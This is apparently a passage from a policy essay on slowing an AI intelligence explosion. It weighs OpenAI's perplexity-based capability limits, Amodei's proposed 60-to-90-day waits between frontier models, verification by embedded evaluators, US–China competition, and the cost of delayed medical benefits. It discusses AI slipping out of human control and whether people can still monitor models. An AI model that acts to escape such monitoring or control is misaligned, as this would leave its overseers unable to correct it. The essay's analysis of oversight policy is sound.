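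The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that even an AI with exactly the right values could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. Altman wrote on X that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures grows and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A developer could pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

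OpenAI wants to set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out, the proposal doesn't specify what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal relies on agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

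Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, but they don't name a figure. With capabilities doubling every four months, a cap of one doubling a year would cut annual growth from eightfold to twofold.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, which Casar described as "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

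Congress could also halt AI development until a new department had set safety rules. Delay would then favour people who want development to stop, because the halt would last until the department finished. President Bush proposed the Department of Homeland Security in June 2002, and most of its agencies joined it the following March. If a department for AI took the same nine months to set up and then spent 24 months on its first rule, the halt would last almost three years. Congress could shorten the halt by letting the department issue temporary rules first, but the public could then comment on them only after development had resumed.

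### What a wait does to the pace

A fixed wait slows a fast developer much more than a slow one. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 70 days and stops all work on the next one during the wait. The table shows how many models it could finish in a year at that pace and with research running ten times faster.

| Wait after each model | Models a year at the normal pace | Models a year with research ten times faster |
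|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 52 |
| 14 days | 4.3 | 17 |
| 60 days | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 2.3 | 3.8 |

During a tenfold intelligence explosion, the 60-day wait in Amodei's proposed law could keep a company finishing about as many models a year as it does now. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would let development run more than three times as fast as now.

The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The wait also limits how often a company can use a better model, but not how much better each one is, so a company might save up its improvements and make fewer, larger jumps. The growth cap that Chan and colleagues suggest would prevent this, if somebody could measure capabilities well enough to enforce it.

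Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six of the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

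### What institutions could do with the time

Anthropic's 14-day period gives its own researchers time to study a new model, which is its stated purpose. It is too short for almost anyone else to respond. Congress passed the CARES Act in eight days, but nearly every member wanted it. Under the reporting deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act, a regulator might not hear of a problem within 14 days.

A six-week slowdown would be shorter than the average White House review of a single draft rule. Sixty days would cover a normal public comment period but leave no time to read the comments. In a year, a fast agency can finish a rule, a citizens' assembly can meet and report, and the members of a treaty like the Montreal Protocol can tighten an existing limit. A year is still too short to pass a law like the EU's AI Act or to complete most new treaties.

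The waits help more if officials can use them all for the same work. An agency that started a new inquiry after every model would have to finish each one in 60 to 90 days. But if it worked on one general rule throughout, six waits would give it the extra 12 to 18 months that Häggström's assumption implies. That is most of the time the driverless-truck rule took, and more than that rule would take if AI shortened the human steps.

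An agency with the power to extend a wait has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether a particular model needs more study. It could do that in 60 days if its evaluators had worked inside the company during the model's training.

### Starting earlier, and other routes to a slower explosion

The most direct way to slow an intelligence explosion is a limit that binds every developer. A country or company that is far ahead could also slow down on its own, giving up some of its lead to be more cautious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds a third option, starting the explosion earlier so that its peak speed is lower.

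Starting an intelligence explosion earlier could help because there would be fewer computer chips to run AI researchers on. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year. If each AI researcher needed the same amount of computing power, an explosion that began two years sooner would start with about one-sixth as many of them. Governments would also have good AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions arrived.

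Developers might also use up some of the easy software improvements before the explosion. Suppose software can become 1,000 times better before it hits a physical limit. In the central estimate based on Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would be 15 times as fast as at the start by the time software reached that limit. If developers had already made the first tenfold improvement at ordinary speed, only a hundredfold improvement would remain, and progress would peak at six times the starting pace.

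In the same estimate, the peak pace depends heavily on that limit. If software could become a million times better, using up a tenfold improvement beforehand would still leave a peak of about 90 times the starting pace.

Starting early also means the first dangerous systems arrive sooner, when companies have had less time to learn to control them and Congress has passed no law to deal with them. Any company that wanted to race could claim to be flattening the peak. If Amodei is right that AI has already begun to improve itself across the industry, little of that process is left to start early. The idea is more useful as a warning about pauses. If chips kept accumulating during a pause on AI research, the explosion that followed might be steeper than it would have been without the pause.

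### Rivals, inspections and the cost of waiting

Brett Guthrie and Ted Lieu, who prefer a kill switch to a general slowdown, objected in October 2026 that rivals would not stop. This objection applies less to a law that binds all American developers than to one company's promise, because the rivals outside the law would be mostly in China.

The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the United States is. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by about four months. If every American company waited 14 days after each 70-day cycle and foreign rivals didn't, American progress would slow to five-sixths of its former speed, and the rivals would catch up in about two years. With a 75-day wait, they would catch up in about eight months. Rivals who learn by copying the leader would take longer, because they would have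 less to copy.

The lead disappears much faster if the rival has its own intelligence explosion. If Chinese research ran ten times faster while a 60-day wait held American companies to the current pace, the four-month lead would be gone in two weeks. A country can therefore slow down alone for a while without losing its lead, but only before its rivals automate their research.

Amodei replies that the United States can restrain China by other means, including export controls on chips and limits on remote access to data centres. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Chip controls could stretch the two weeks considerably, because an explosion needs computing power. They couldn't guarantee anything, which is why Amodei's first essay also proposed global coordination. The US–China dialogue would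 be the obvious place to discuss it.

A limit on AI development also needs someone to check that companies follow it. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Anthropic's delay is just as hard to confirm, because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post still argues that something was postponed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

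Evaluators with employee-like access could check fairly easily whether a company is keeping to a wait by looking at which model each research job used. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, and Chan and colleagues mention the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants. But thezvi reports that companies haven't yet given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

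The exemption for safety work would be harder to check. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety work, but it also makes the model better at writing code for its successor. For now, Anthropic alone decides which projects qualify. An outside evaluator could decide instead, though companies would probably keep submitting borderline projects.

A cap on capability is even harder to check than a wait. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from internal code that outsiders can't inspect. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

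The most serious objection to slowing AI development may be that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year later would mean about six million more deaths.

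Slowing AI by a year might be worthwhile even if delayed cures led to six million more deaths. The delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by more than about one in 1,300. People who think the risk is tiny, or that a year's delay wouldn't reduce it, will reject this trade. The six million estimate is probably too high, because hospitals could keep using existing models during the delay, and new drugs would still need trials, which AI can only partly speed up. A one-year delay in AI might therefore delay cures by much less than a year.

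Slowing AI development would help only if people used the extra time well. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk. He may well be right where researchers are concerned, since they have plenty of models to study and good reasons to study them.

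There is less reason to expect the same of legislators. OpenAI's pause in September gave Congress a little time too, but the House left for its election recess. Slowing development can't help much while the main obstacle is that the people in charge disagree, though it raises the chance that an election will settle the matter before further AI development determines the outcome.

A law could make the wait less likely to be wasted by giving the agency a specific job to do during it. The law could require the agency to publish its assessment of a new model by day 60, and allow a longer wait only if the agency also published a short list of unsolved problems. If the agency published nothing, the wait would end on day 90. Companies would then benefit from a missed deadline, so the agency would need enough staff to meet it. If the wait instead continued until the agency published, opponents of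 AI could stop development by cutting the agency's funding.

### Getting the speed limit through Congress

A law limiting the speed of AI development has to go through the same slow steps as any other law. Companies could agree on a limit among themselves sooner, but Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that getting all the leading developers to agree would be hard in any case.

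The new Congress may be more willing to act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Democratic leaders could push a bill through after they take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may be unfriendly. They would still need some Republican votes. Amodei also reopens the dispute over preemption, since he wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. A state could then adopt its own limit on the pace of AI development while Congress was still debating.

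How soon a required wait takes effect depends on how Congress writes the law as well as when it passes. Suppose the president signed a bill in July 2027 that left the length of the wait to an agency, and the agency took 24 months to make the rule. The requirement would then begin in July 2029. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028, so the requirement could arrive a year after companies most needed it.

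Congress could instead write a 60-day wait into the statute, binding from the day it is signed. The agency could then use its 24 months to set the capability thresholds, which are harder to define. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has proposed a number for them.
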